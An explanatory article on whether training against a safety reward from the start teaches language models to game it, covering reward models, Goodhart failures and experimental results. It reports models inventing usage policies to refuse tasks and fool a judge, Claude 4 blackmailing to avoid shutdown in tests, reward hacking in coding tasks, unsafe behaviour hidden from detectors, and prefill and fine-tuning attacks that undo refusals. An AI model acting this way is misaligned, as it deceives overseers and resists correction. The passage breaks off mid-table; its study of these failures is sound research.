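# Does applying a safety reward throughout training teach models to game it?

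## What a safety reward is, and how it can be applied late or throughout training

A safety reward is a score for how safe a text or action is. Developers use it to train a language model to behave more safely. The score usually comes from another neural network, which may be a reward model that outputs a single number, a classifier that sorts text into categories such as safe and unsafe, or a general-purpose language model that grades text according to written instructions (a judge model). All of these count as safety signals.

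AI labs mostly apply safety signals late, in a fairly short phase after a model has acquired most of its abilities. Some researchers would instead apply them at every stage, starting with the first pass over raw text. The main worry about this proposal is that every safety score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what developers want, and a model that trains on a proxy for long enough may learn to satisfy it without becoming safe. But late safety training relies on proxies too. How much the timing matters depends a good deal on where a signal enters training and what the model can do to raise its score.

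### Where a safety signal can enter training

Training begins with pretraining, in which the network learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes Beam, an open-weight model pretrained on 23.8 trillion tokens. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives and has no settled habit of answering questions or declining requests. Supervised fine-tuning then continues the same next-token training on a small, curated set of requests paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a reward model or another checker scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely.

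Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning together make up post-training. According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the standard recipe around the release of ChatGPT was to fine-tune on about 10,000 examples, train a reward model on about 100,000 prompts, and then run reinforcement learning on roughly another 100,000. By 2026 the leading laboratories ran many such rounds, and several trained a set of specialist models and merged them at the end.

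During pretraining, a safety signal mostly selects or labels text. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes classifiers that score documents on five levels of risk. Its pipeline combines two kinds of classifier and keeps the higher risk score, to miss as little unsafe text as possible. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) keeps the original text and inserts safety tags and reflections between its segments.

Developers can use a safety signal to choose which example answers to fine-tune a model on. Reflection AI, for example, gave a model its safety policy and had it write several answers to each request, then had a judge model discard those that complied with harmful requests or refused benign ones. Developers can also use a safety signal to rank answers. A person or a judge model marks the safer of two answers to the same request, and developers either train on those pairs directly or use them to build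 a reward model.

In each of these cases the model trains on a fixed set of texts or comparisons, so the training is off-policy. Reinforcement learning is usually on-policy, meaning that the reward is based on what the model itself has just written. The model can therefore find high-scoring behavior that nobody put into the data.

### How comparisons become a reward

Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model of preference, which Lambert sets out in detail. Suppose that answers A and B to the same request have scores r_A and r_B. The probability that a judge prefers A is then

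P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of 2 points gives 0.88. To build the reward model, developers take a language model, add a layer that outputs one number, and train the whole network to minimize −ln σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), averaged over their comparisons. When an annotator preferred a refusal, the loss is 0.13 if the reward model already scores the refusal 2 points above the alternative. If it scores the refusal 2 points below, the loss is 2.13 and the correction is much larger.

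Only differences between scores enter the formula, so adding 100 to every score would change nothing. This kind of reward model can therefore rank one answer as safer than another, but no score means "safe enough". Even when both answers are dangerous, one still gets a higher score. Classifiers and judge models can label an answer safe or unsafe in absolute terms, but someone has to choose the cutoff or write the grading rule.

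The model in training, which the literature calls the policy and writes as π, then trains against the reward model. Unchecked, this can push it into repeated text, sudden changes of language or strings of odd characters. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, π_ref, which is most often the fine-tuned model from which reinforcement learning started. The policy maximizes

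average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Most implementations of reinforcement learning from human feedback used this KL penalty as of 2026, Lambert reports.

KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) ln( P(x) / Q(x) ).

With the natural logarithm, its unit is the nat. Take a model that can respond to a certain harmful request in only two ways, by refusing or by complying. The reference model does each half the time, and after training the policy refuses 90% of the time. Then

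KL = 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.53 − 0.16 = 0.37 nats.

An unchanged policy would have a divergence of zero, and one that refused 99% of the time would have a divergence of 0.64. Swapping the two models in the formula gives 0.51 instead of 0.37, so KL divergence is not strictly a distance, although practitioners often call it one.

Now let the reward be 1 for refusing and 0 for complying. The best policy under the penalty multiplies each reference probability by e^(reward/β) and rescales the results to sum to one. It refuses 88% of the time with β = 0.5 and more than 99.99% of the time with β = 0.1.

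The penalty depends only on how far the policy moves, so it penalizes a step toward real safety and an equally large step toward a blind spot in the reward model equally. It also requires a reference model worth staying near, which is available late in training but not in the first steps of pretraining, which start from random weights.

### Goodhart's law and the errors of a safety signal

In a 1975 discussion of monetary policy, the British economist Charles Goodhart wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ..." This is now called Goodhart's law. The popular version comes from a 1997 article by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Goodhart's wording is more useful for safety training because it attributes the collapse to pressure. Much of the difference between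 early and late training is in how much pressure, and what kind, they put on a safety signal.

In machine learning, the corresponding failure is overoptimization, in which further training raises the proxy score but lowers the true quantity. Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but worse on new examples of the same task. An overoptimized model gets better at what the score measures, on new examples as well as old ones, but the score measures the wrong thing. Testing the model on new prompts with the same safety signal would therefore not reveal the problem.

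*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind such failures, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) explains what each would mean for a reward model. A safety classifier can fail in all four ways.

The mildest is noise, or "regressional" Goodhart. A classifier might give two equally dangerous answers safety scores of 0.3 and 0.6 through nothing but accidents of wording, and training then favors the second. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this as unavoidable with any inexact measure, since choosing the highest scores always means choosing some lucky ones. The harm has a limit, though. If the score equals true safety plus independent noise, and both follow a normal distribution, then the share of any gain in score that is real equals

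Var(safety) / (Var(safety) + Var(noise)).

If the variances are equal, half the apparent improvement is real. True safety rises more slowly than the score but never falls, so this kind of simple noise cannot cause overoptimization.

Inputs unlike the classifier's training data are a worse problem ("extremal" Goodhart). A classifier trained on ordinary English conversations may pass dangerous instructions written in a cipher. Optimization makes such cases more common because it moves the policy's outputs away from the kind of text the classifier was trained on. Gao and colleagues expected this mechanism to be the main reason true quality eventually fell in their experiments.

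A classifier can also rely on surface features that accompany safety without causing it, which is one form of "causal" Goodhart. Safe answers to harmful requests often open with an apology, so a classifier may reward an apologetic tone, and a policy may learn to apologize and then give the harmful instructions. Relying on surface features can also lead models to refuse harmless requests. Lambert recalls chat models of 2023 that declined to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, which means stopping a running program. He warns against blaming the training method alone, since the developers' choices of data and guidelines also affected which requests the models refused.

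Deliberate exploitation, or "adversarial" Goodhart, requires a more capable model. For example, a model that had worked out that a judge model was grading it might add a note telling the judge that a safety team had approved the request. Gao and colleagues thought their 2022 models were too weak for such strategies and cautioned that their results might not hold once models could carry them out. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) includes manipulation of the judge and tampering with tests or logs as separate categories in its taxonomy of how models exploit rewards.

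### The two regimes, and what laboratories do now

A continuous safety reward is a safety signal that developers apply at every stage of training, alongside capabilities training. Late safety training is a comparatively short phase after the model has learned most of its capabilities. Real pipelines fall somewhere between the two. Most production systems still rely on alignment after pretraining, according to *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026). But developers also commonly filter the pretraining text for safety, and *A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety* (2025) lists simple rules, such as website blocklists and keyword matching, among the most widely adopted methods. This filtering happens early, but it isn't a reward because it only changes the text the model is trained on and doesn't score the model's behavior.

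Beam gives a fairly complete picture of current practice at one laboratory, Reflection AI. The company removed duplicates, sexual content and sensitive personal data from the pretraining text, and left detectors for particular harms to future work. In post-training, it trained one copy of the pretrained model with large-scale reinforcement learning for capabilities, and a second copy with separate fine-tuning and reinforcement learning for safety and alignment. It then merged the two by distillation, training a final model to imitate both. The company therefore applied the safety reward after pretraining but in parallel with much of the capability training, which neatly fits neither the definition of late nor that of throughout.

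Safety examples made up only 1.6% of the second model's fine-tuning data, and safety tasks had a fixed weight of only 5% in its reinforcement learning. The reward came from a judge model that received context suited to each task. For a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals, that context included the underlying harmful request. If a request was harmful, the model passed by refusing or redirecting it and failed by answering it. If a request was harmless, the model passed by answering it and failed by refusing or redirecting it. The reward therefore measured refusal behavior, which is only a proxy for safety.

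Even at that weight, the reward noticeably changed behavior, partly in unintended ways. During reinforcement learning, refusal of harmful requests rose by 8.3% relative to the fine-tuned model, but compliance with harmless requests fell by 10.5%, even though the judge penalized needless refusals. The task mix had five harmful requests for every harmless one, which may partly explain the shift toward refusal. Distillation then partly reversed this shift, lowering refusal of harmful requests by 4.4% and raising compliance with harmless ones by 9.9%.

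Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues at Meta (2026) came closer to a continuous safety reward in *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* by scoring a model's own outputs during pretraining. They argue that filtering out unsafe text is not enough, because a model that never sees such text never learns to steer away from it. Their method splits documents into chunks of 128 tokens and gathers candidate continuations for each chunk: the original text, a safer rewrite by an already trained model, and several attempts by the model in training. A judge scores the candidates for safety and quality, and the model trains toward the winner. The model's own attempts mostly lose early on, but the judge picks them more often as the model improves, so training becomes more on-policy. The safety experiments used a model of 1.4 billion parameters, against Beam's 501 billion, and covered only pretraining, so they also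 stop short of applying a safety reward at every stage.

The judge that Tan and colleagues trained also gives some idea of how imperfect a safety signal is under favorable conditions. They trained it only on texts that a larger model had labeled the same way eight times out of eight, which excluded the doubtful cases, yet its agreement with those labels leveled off at about 94%. They had good reason to score quality as well as safety. When they removed the judge in one comparison run and trained the model on single continuations of its own, its output collapsed into meaningless but safe strings of words and symbols. A judge that scored only safety would have given this output the highest score, though no safety reward caused the collapse.

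## The objection: more training on a flawed safety signal produces better gaming of it

Even under favorable conditions, the judge that Tan and colleagues trained made mistakes. Critics of a continuous safety reward start from errors of that kind. In its strongest form, their argument runs as follows:

1. Every safety signal has errors, so some unsafe outputs score as safe.
2. Training makes high-scoring outputs more likely, including unsafe ones that score well by mistake.
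3. The longer a model trains against a signal, the more of these errors it finds.
4. As training removes the unsafe behavior that the signal detects, what remains is increasingly the behavior that the signal misses.
5. A model that trains on a safety signal at every stage therefore ends up looking safer than it is, and by a wider margin than if it had trained on the same signal briefly at the end.

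### Which premises are empirical

Premise 1 is an empirical claim that hardly anyone disputes. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022) that collecting more labels would not fix the errors. Human raters make systematic mistakes, so a model that learned their judgments perfectly would learn the mistakes too. An output can also score well because it deceived the person scoring it.

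Premise 2 follows from how reinforcement learning works, provided the model produces a wrongly scored output that training can then reinforce. In off-policy training, the data must already contain that output.

The comparison between long and short training rests on premise 3, that more training finds more errors. This premise needs experimental evidence, and Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) provide some in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. Their gold scorer was a large open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, which rated answers from 0 to 9. They trained smaller judges, of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, to reproduce those ratings. Then they used reinforcement learning to train three chat models against the smaller judges, mostly for about 1,000 steps or more, and compared the smaller judges' scores with the gold scorer's on new prompts.

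Some of the small judges gave ratings without reasoning first. Most models trained against these judges reached the maximum score of 9, but the gold scorer's ratings peaked and then fell, and every model ended in severe reward hacking. Neither a larger judge nor a KL penalty prevented the fall, though the larger judge delayed it and raised the peak.

Other small judges wrote out their reasoning before giving a rating, as the gold scorer did. Training with these judges raised the gold ratings too, slowly until somewhere between 700 and 1,000 steps and then fast. But one of the trained models had learned to trick the gold scorer. In the 100 or so outputs that the researchers inspected, it consistently refused the request, made up a usage policy forbidding exactly that request, and added a note praising its own refusal. Asked for a 350-word essay on habits that lead to success, it replied that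 platform policy did not allow it to write text. The researchers rewrote the gold scorer's instructions to target this trick, but the scorer still gave high ratings.

These results support premise 3 fairly well. The fake refusals took hundreds of steps to emerge, so a much shorter run would probably have missed them. A model of 8 billion parameters also learned to fool a judge of 120 billion, which is striking because Gao and colleagues had considered their own models too weak for such strategies in 2022. But the judges scored general quality, with harmlessness as only one of the criteria, so the result applies to a dedicated safety signal only by analogy. All of the training also came after pretraining, on finished chat models, so the experiment compares more training with less and doesn't show whether early training is worse than late.

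When developers choose a safety signal, a judge's accuracy on a fixed set of examples is a poor guide to how it will hold up once a model optimizes against it. Of two judges with 4 billion parameters each, the reasoning judge agreed with the gold scorer slightly less than the non-reasoning one (86 against 87, where 100 is perfect agreement), yet the two led to completely different behavior in training.

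### What a detector selects for

Premise 4, that the unsafe behavior left after training is what the signal misses, follows almost from arithmetic alone. If a classifier catches 90 out of 100 kinds of unsafe behavior and training eliminates those 90, the classifier will miss the ten that remain. The model now looks perfectly safe to the classifier, and it is also much safer than before. So premise 4 implies that the model is less safe than it looks, but not that training made anything worse.

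Yudkowsky makes the stronger claim that optimizing against a detector of unaligned thoughts partly optimizes for aligned thoughts and partly for unaligned ones "that are harder to detect." A small calculation shows how both can happen at once. Suppose a model does a task safely 90% of the time, takes an unsafe shortcut that a detector would catch 9% of the time, and takes one the detector would miss 1% of the time. Either shortcut earns one extra point of task reward. With a KL penalty of strength β = 0.2, the best policy multiplies the probability of each shortcut by e^(1/0.2), or about 148, and then rescales all the probabilities so they sum to 1. Now suppose we add a detector with a penalty large enough to eliminate the shortcuts it catches.

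| | Safe | Unsafe, detectable | Unsafe, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| Task reward only | 6% | 85% | 9% |
| Task reward and detector | 38% | 0% | 62% |

Compared with training on the task reward alone, adding the detector multiplies both safe behavior and unsafe behavior that the detector misses by about 6.6. Total unsafe behavior falls from 94% to 62%, but the detector misses all of what remains. The outcome depends heavily on how much extra reward the shortcuts earn. If they earned none, the undetected kind would rise only from 1% to 1.1%. Applying the detector after the task training instead of during it would produce the same final mix.

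Yudkowsky was writing about detectors that read a model's thoughts, and not every critic extends his point to classifiers that read its answers. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026), a post about training against monitors of a model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering), quotes the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's rule that developers may train on a model's final output but never on the techniques they use to see how the model reached it. That rule would permit a safety reward on finished answers at any stage of training.

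John Wentworth objects to training on outputs as well. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), he imagines a software executive who pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers fix some bugs, but they also stop the program from reporting errors. Customers are no better off, and the executive can no longer see what needs fixing. Wentworth thinks reinforcement learning from human feedback works the same way. It solves some problems in the short term but makes the others harder to see, and therefore harder to fix.

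Wentworth's argument applies even if the model does not intend to deceive anyone. People systematically overlook some things, and training on their approval favors whatever they overlook. He mentions a neural network that was being trained to grasp a ball but instead learned to put its hand in front of the ball, so that it appeared to a human observer to be grasping it.

A commenter on the post objected that Wentworth assumes the cycle of testing and fixing either works or fails. The commenter argued that human feedback fixes some problems and hides others, and that the net effect can be good enough if developers don't overuse it. Wentworth replied that intermediate cases, where this extra help would decide the outcome, are too rare to matter. He put the chance that relying on trial and error fails for advanced AI at close to 1. His examples show that feedback can hide problems, but they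 give little support for an estimate that high. The commenter's condition about overuse is more relevant, because applying a safety reward throughout training would mean using such feedback more.

### Byrnes's answer to ongoing character training

The most direct objection to continuous safety training comes from Steven Byrnes, who mainly studies the safety of hypothetical AI systems that learn as the brain does. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), he argues that today's language models owe their abilities and decent behavior to imitating human text, and that a superintelligence (ASI) would have to go far beyond that text. As a test case, he imagines AI systems in a sealed box inventing whole new sciences over the equivalent of centuries, with no human input.

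Byrnes doubts that language models could ever do this. He thinks it would require constantly updating their weights toward some objective, which would gradually dilute whatever the models had absorbed from people. Pursuing an objective that hard also distorts it, so that a rule such as "it's bad to lie" turns into "it's bad to get caught lying."

In the comments, another researcher suggested mixing in character training throughout the process, so that good behavior would always make up a substantial share of the updates. Character training teaches a model to display the traits set out in a written document, often called a constitution. Byrnes's answer, which the same researcher later quoted at length in *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, depends on who does the judging.

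Suppose first that the model judges itself as it changes. It writes a response with the constitution in its context, then trains toward that response. According to Byrnes, this works because in human writing, a statement like "I will be honest" tends to come before honest text. If people had always announced their honesty and then lied, a constitution that promised honesty would train the model to lie. The method therefore relies on the model staying close to the statistics of its pretraining text. The further continual learning moves the model away from those statistics, the less reason there is to expect the method to work.

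Developers could instead use a judge whose weights never change. Byrnes expects a model optimized strongly against this judge to find something like a jailbreak for it. If the optimization is weak, as with a KL penalty that allows only small changes, the model may eventually drift too far for small corrections to bring it back. He ends with "Or something like that," so this argument is only a sketch.

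As a dilemma, it comes to this:

- A judge that changes with the model loses its anchor in human text.
- A fixed judge under strong optimization gets exploited.
- A fixed judge under weak optimization cannot keep up with the drift.

### Whether the dilemma covers every case

Optimization pressure varies by degree, so the dilemma holds only if the least pressure that would offset the drift is greater than the most the judge can withstand. Byrnes offers no argument that it is. The range of pressure that would offset the drift without defeating the judge probably does narrow as a model becomes more capable, since the model has more ways to drift and more ways to fool the judge. But if any of that range remains, drift and correction can balance, as the researcher who made the proposal expects.

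Byrnes's scenario also assumes no human help. In an ordinary training run, developers can retrain the judge on failures they have found or replace it with a better one. Such a judge is neither fixed nor identical to the model being trained. Retraining may cause problems, but different ones from those Byrnes describes.

A judge can also accept or reject episodes instead of scoring them. *Consent-Based RL*, a proposal for letting models approve their own training, would have a saved copy of the early model review each episode this way before any training on it. The model in training would then have no judge's score to maximize, which should reduce the pressure to fool the judge. But an episode that fooled the judge and earned a high task reward would still get through, and training would reinforce it.

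*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* suggests a more targeted response to a detected failure than a penalty. The judge would describe the misbehavior in general terms, developers would draw a principle from the description, and the model would train on the principle. This seems less likely to teach concealment, because the principle also covers hidden versions of the behavior. But it works only if the words of the principle keep their usual meaning for the model, and Byrnes expects continual learning to erode that meaning.

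All three branches also assume that the model can search for outputs that the judge will rate highly. Selecting or labeling text for pretraining involves no such search. The dilemma therefore describes three ways an ordinary training run could fail, but does not show that one of them must happen. The argument is stronger in the case Byrnes had in mind, where a system keeps learning unattended for a very long time.

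### Three claims that critics run together

The objection often mixes claims about the amount of training, its order, and what the developer can see, each of which could be true without the others.

Byrnes stated the claim about the amount of training most clearly in an earlier post, *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025). In it, a hypothetical agent's desires come to match its reward function ever more closely, including the function's mistakes. The longer this continues, the more the agent exploits those mistakes, other things being equal. Byrnes considers it too crude to simply stop updating the desires at some point, and he thinks that stopping early has dangers of its own. The agent's desires would depend on the path its training happened to take, and it would have to apply concepts learned in training to situations it had never met. He calls the choice "pick your poison",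 so his argument doesn't favor brief training as such.

A safety signal that runs throughout training at a low weight, like the 5% that Reflection AI used, could push a model less in total than a short phase that trains only on that signal.

The claim about order is that early exploits become habits. Byrnes describes an AI in a laboratory that sometimes breaks a rule without getting caught, at first in small ways it could plausibly excuse. Each violation leads to reward, so the AI learns that breaking rules unseen is good in general and moves on to worse violations. Byrnes bases this argument on how reinforcement learning works, not on an experiment, and it assumes that breaking rules unseen is usually rewarded. One commenter on his 2026 post doubted that assumption, arguing that following the rules may earn more reward if opportunities to cheat in secret are rare and the punishment for getting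 caught is high. Byrnes replied that a superintelligence could work out what its overseers were looking for and behave well whenever they might be watching.

That reply applies to very capable systems. A model early in pretraining is not one and cannot plan around an overseer, so any exploits it learns then are likely to be shallow, such as an apologetic tone. Whether shallow habits survive trillions of tokens of later training is an open question, and the argument includes no reason to think bad habits last longer than good ones.

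Wentworth's main concern is that the developer loses the ability to notice unsafe behavior. This can happen even when the model has become safer, as in the example where unsafe behavior fell from 94% to 62% and all of it became invisible. The concern applies as soon as a signal enters training, whether early or late. How much harm this does depends on whether the developer has kept other tests whose mistakes differ from those of the training signal.

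One experiment could separate the three. Developers would train three copies of a model against the same judge, at the same weight. The first copy would get 1,000 steps of safety training spread throughout its development, the second would get 1,000 steps at the end, and the third would get 10,000 steps at the end. They would then measure each copy's true safety independently of the judge.

If only the amount of training matters, the two copies with 1,000 steps should show the same gap between the judge's score and true safety, and the copy with 10,000 should show a wider one. If early exploits become habits, the copy with spread-out training should do worse than the one that got the same number of steps at the end, and its exploits should last longer after the developers repair the judge. If Wentworth's concern is right, all three copies will score well with the judge, so a developer who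 has only that score will not be able to tell which of them is unsafe. This concern does not imply any particular ranking in true safety.

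## The reply: late, brief safety training is no harder to exploit

Supporters of a continuous safety reward point out that Wentworth's concern applies to a safety signal at any stage of training. Late safety training also uses imperfect signals, so if imperfection rules out a safety reward throughout training, it should rule out a late one too. The model is also more capable by the time late training starts, so it should be better at finding a judge's mistakes. And a short phase may change little more than surface behavior, such as how the model opens an answer.

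This reply defends applying a safety reward throughout training by arguing that the accepted practice, late and brief safety training, is no harder to exploit. But "exploit" can mean two things here. A model can exploit a safety signal during training by scoring well without being safe, and an attacker can exploit whatever weaknesses remain afterward. Much of the evidence for the reply concerns attackers, while the dispute over when to apply safety training is mainly about whether the model learns to game it.

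### Late training also relies on proxies

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher whom *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* quotes, argues that all training optimizes some proxy for desired behavior. He was discussing which signals to train on, not when to use them. He sees no fundamental reason to allow training on a model's answers but forbid training on its internal activity, only open empirical questions.

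His point also applies to timing, since waiting to use a judge does not make it perfect. But the same judge may make more mistakes early in training. If it was trained on answers from finished assistants, a half-trained model's text will differ from its training data.

Late safety training can involve several proxies, as it does in Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic introduced in 2022. The model first criticizes and revises its own answers according to written principles, then trains on the revisions. It is then trained by reinforcement learning against a reward model for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The reward model is trained on human labels for helpfulness, but its harmlessness labels come from a language model that picks the less harmful of two answers. The harmlessness score therefore approximates the language model's labels, which are themselves a proxy for harmlessness.

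Finished models also have faults that look like the result of training against fallible graders. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, says that models oversell incomplete work, play down its problems and make their failures less obvious. Rohan Subramani, who wrote *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* and had proposed ongoing character training to Byrnes, accepts that these are systematic failures. He still thinks that current models are helpful, honest and harmless in most contexts, which he takes as a sign that training against proxies has worked fairly well so far. This is a slight problem for the parity argument, because the better late training works, the less developers stand to gain from replacing it.

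### How deep late training goes

The best-known evidence that late safety training is superficial comes from Qi, Panda and colleagues' *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024). They compared the chat versions of Llama 2 and Gemma, each with about 7 billion parameters, with their base models. They gave the models 330 harmful instructions and used GPT-4 to judge whether each answer was harmful. Llama's chat model began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

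The researchers then made the base models start their answers with a refusal. Base Llama's rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 14.4% when the answer had to begin with "I apologize", and to 2.1% with "I apologize, but I cannot". Base Gemma's rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0% with the longer phrase. Refusals are rarely followed by compliance in the ordinary text that base models imitate.

A model can therefore earn most of the reward for refusing by learning a few opening words, and the chat models seem to have done this. Qi and colleagues measured the KL divergence between each chat model and its base model at every token of a harmful answer, and found it was much higher over the first few tokens than later. When they supplied the opening of a harmful answer, the chat models' rate of harmful output rose from almost zero to more than half. Fine-tuning Llama's chat model on 100 harmful examples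 raised its rate from 1.5% to 87.9% in six weight updates.

Newer models have the same weakness. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell et al., 2025) found that 25 tokens of a harmful answer cut refusal rates from nearly 100% to below 10% in several models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss. Claude Sonnet 4 was more resistant, but it refused less than 25% of the time after 100 tokens.

It is less clear that late safety training is shallow because it is short. Qi and colleagues attribute the shallowness to the training examples. People who write examples for fine-tuning almost never begin with harmful advice and then break off to refuse. In reinforcement learning, once the model has learned to open with a refusal, it hardly ever produces the harmful openings that training would need to correct. If a model opens with a refusal for 99.9% of harmful requests, only about 100 of its next 100,000 practice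 answers to such requests will begin any other way. Training ten times as long would add about 900 more, or fewer if the refusal rate kept rising. A safety reward applied throughout training would have the same problem if it scored the same sort of answers.

Qi and colleagues instead changed the data, training a model on answers that start harmfully and then turn into refusals. This made it more resistant to several common attacks. Zhang and colleagues tested the method against longer openings. After 500 harmful tokens, an ordinary Gemma 2 chat model refused at most 1.3% of the time on each of four test sets, while a version with the extra training refused between 47% and 61% of the time. The protection still weakened as the harmful opening got longer. The test probably understates how often both models recovered somewhat, because it counted only stock phrases such as "I cannot" within the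 next 50 tokens and missed answers that turned safe without one.

Pretraining could offer broader coverage. Its documents contain unsafe passages of every length, and the method of Tan and colleagues trains a model to continue safely from whatever came before. This may be an advantage of starting early, but it comes from the kind of examples used, and developers could also use that kind in a late phase.

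Zhang and colleagues also found that models detect harm much more reliably than they refuse. Inserting the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn partway through a harmful answer made many models refuse. Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate returned to over 95%, even after 500 harmful tokens. A linear classifier that read a model's internal state at this marker could tell harmful conversations from harmless ones with more than 99.5% accuracy. It worked nearly as well on a DeepSeek model that often failed to refuse.

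The shallow part was therefore the connection between recognizing harm and stopping. The experiment cannot show where the recognition came from, and pretraining may have supplied much of it. Either way, a brief safety phase does not have to teach a model what harm is from scratch, so brevity is less of a handicap than the parity argument suggests.

### Safety training that covered chat but not tools

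Anthropic's Claude 4 models failed differently, sometimes blackmailing an engineer in fictional tests to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute this mainly to a gap in the safety training. Nearly all of that training consisted of conversations, but in the tests the model acted on its own, using tools such as email. With little relevant safety training, it fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave in dramatic stories.

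The researchers concluded that the training rewards were not the main cause of the blackmail. The case supports only part of the parity argument, because late safety training left a serious weakness but the model had not learned to game the safety signal.

Their attempts to fix this are better evidence on how much brevity matters. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts of an AI facing similar temptations, after using a judge model to remove any in which it misbehaved. The average rate of misbehavior on three tests (blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime) fell only from 22% to 15%. Selecting transcripts with the preference model from Anthropic's regular training worked even worse. Kutasov and colleagues think this model was a poor judge of how an AI should behave in such situations, which would make it a good example of a late safety signal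 with a serious flaw.

Misbehavior fell to about 3% when the AI in the transcripts reasoned about its ethics and values instead of merely ignoring the temptation, and to about 1% with a larger set of 85 million tokens. Conversations in which Claude advised a user on an ethical dilemma did equally well with only 3 million tokens, even though they were less similar to the tests. The quality of the advice was crucial. Without a step in which Claude rewrote its answers to fit Anthropic's constitution, the rate of misbehavior was 19%.

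The advice conversations also gave the best overall result on a broader assessment of misaligned behavior. Training directly on situations like the tests reduced misbehavior in the tests but didn't improve results on the broader assessment. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained this way, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, yet it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

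A brief phase of safety training can therefore affect behavior well beyond its own examples, even when a larger one fails to. Some evidence also supports intervening earlier. Kutasov and colleagues trained a base model on documents about the constitution and stories of AIs behaving well, before it learned to chat. Blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, and in a related experiment the benefits of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. But these were fixed texts with no score for the model to raise, so the results provide little evidence about how a reward applied throughout training would perform.

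### Whether more capable models exploit rewards more

Wang and colleagues offer an explanation for why more capable models might exploit rewards more. A reward compresses many things people care about into a single score, so very different behaviors can score the same. For example, a valid proof and a convincing fabrication might both get full marks. Training favors whichever is easier to produce, and a more capable model can produce more kinds of convincing fake. They support this explanation, which they call the Proxy Compression Hypothesis, with argument rather than measurement.

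Anthropic has reached a similar view from experience, writing in an assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models that reducing reward hacking in reinforcement learning gets harder as models advance.

It is well established that language models exploit loopholes. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four games with built-in flaws, including a misleading metric and an opportunity to tamper with the reward. Models often learned to exploit these flaws without being told to. These results show that models exploit rewards, but the parity argument requires evidence about whether stronger models do so more.

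The evidence is mixed. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute trained four open models on programming problems with three deliberate loopholes. One loophole let a program exit before the tests could check its output. When the prompt described the loopholes and asked the models not to use them, all four learned to cheat under most settings.

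In a second setup, the prompt gave no hints, and the models knew of the loopholes only from earlier training on about 70,000 synthetic documents. Two Olmo models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, learned to cheat, while two gpt-oss models, with 20 and 120 billion, did not. The largest model therefore exploited the reward less than the smallest. But prior training may have mattered more than size, because OpenAI had already put the gpt-oss models through post-training, and the Olmo models came from an earlier stage.

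Golechha and colleagues also had to choose harder problems to get the models to cheat consistently, especially the more capable ones, probably because a capable model can solve an easy problem honestly and has little to gain from cheating. Something similar could happen with a safety reward. A stronger model may be better at fooling the judge, but it may also be better at writing an answer that is both safe and useful. Greater capability therefore makes late training easier to exploit only if fooling the judge is still the easier way to get a high score.

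Late exploits would be more worrying if they led to misconduct elsewhere, and here too the results vary. After learning to cheat, one of the 7-billion-parameter models framed a colleague in 65% of the tests that offered the chance, but gave misaligned answers to only 5.5% of questions about its attitudes. Other runs showed much less misconduct. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports the result in its title for gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, a large open model, after similar training on coding tasks with loopholes. All of these models were rewarded for code, so the results are indirect evidence about safety training.

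### Drift and repeated correction

Subramani also argues in favor of continuous safety training in his answer to Byrnes's dilemma. He suggests that gradual drift away from good behavior and regular correction could form a stable cycle in which the model never strays far. He thinks this is more likely if developers use several strong and varied proxies and respond to misbehavior with principles, not just penalties. He presents this as a reason for moderate optimism but doesn't support it with an experiment.

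A simple calculation shows roughly what the cycle could achieve. Suppose a model goes through 100 rounds of capability training, and each round adds one unit of drift. The judge can detect 90% of each round's drift. One pass of safety training removes 80% of the detectable drift present at that moment.

| Safety training | Detectable drift at the end | Hidden drift at the end |
|---|---|---|
| One pass after every round | 0.2 | 10 |
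| One pass at the very end | 18 | 10 |
| Four passes at the very end | 0.1 | 10 |

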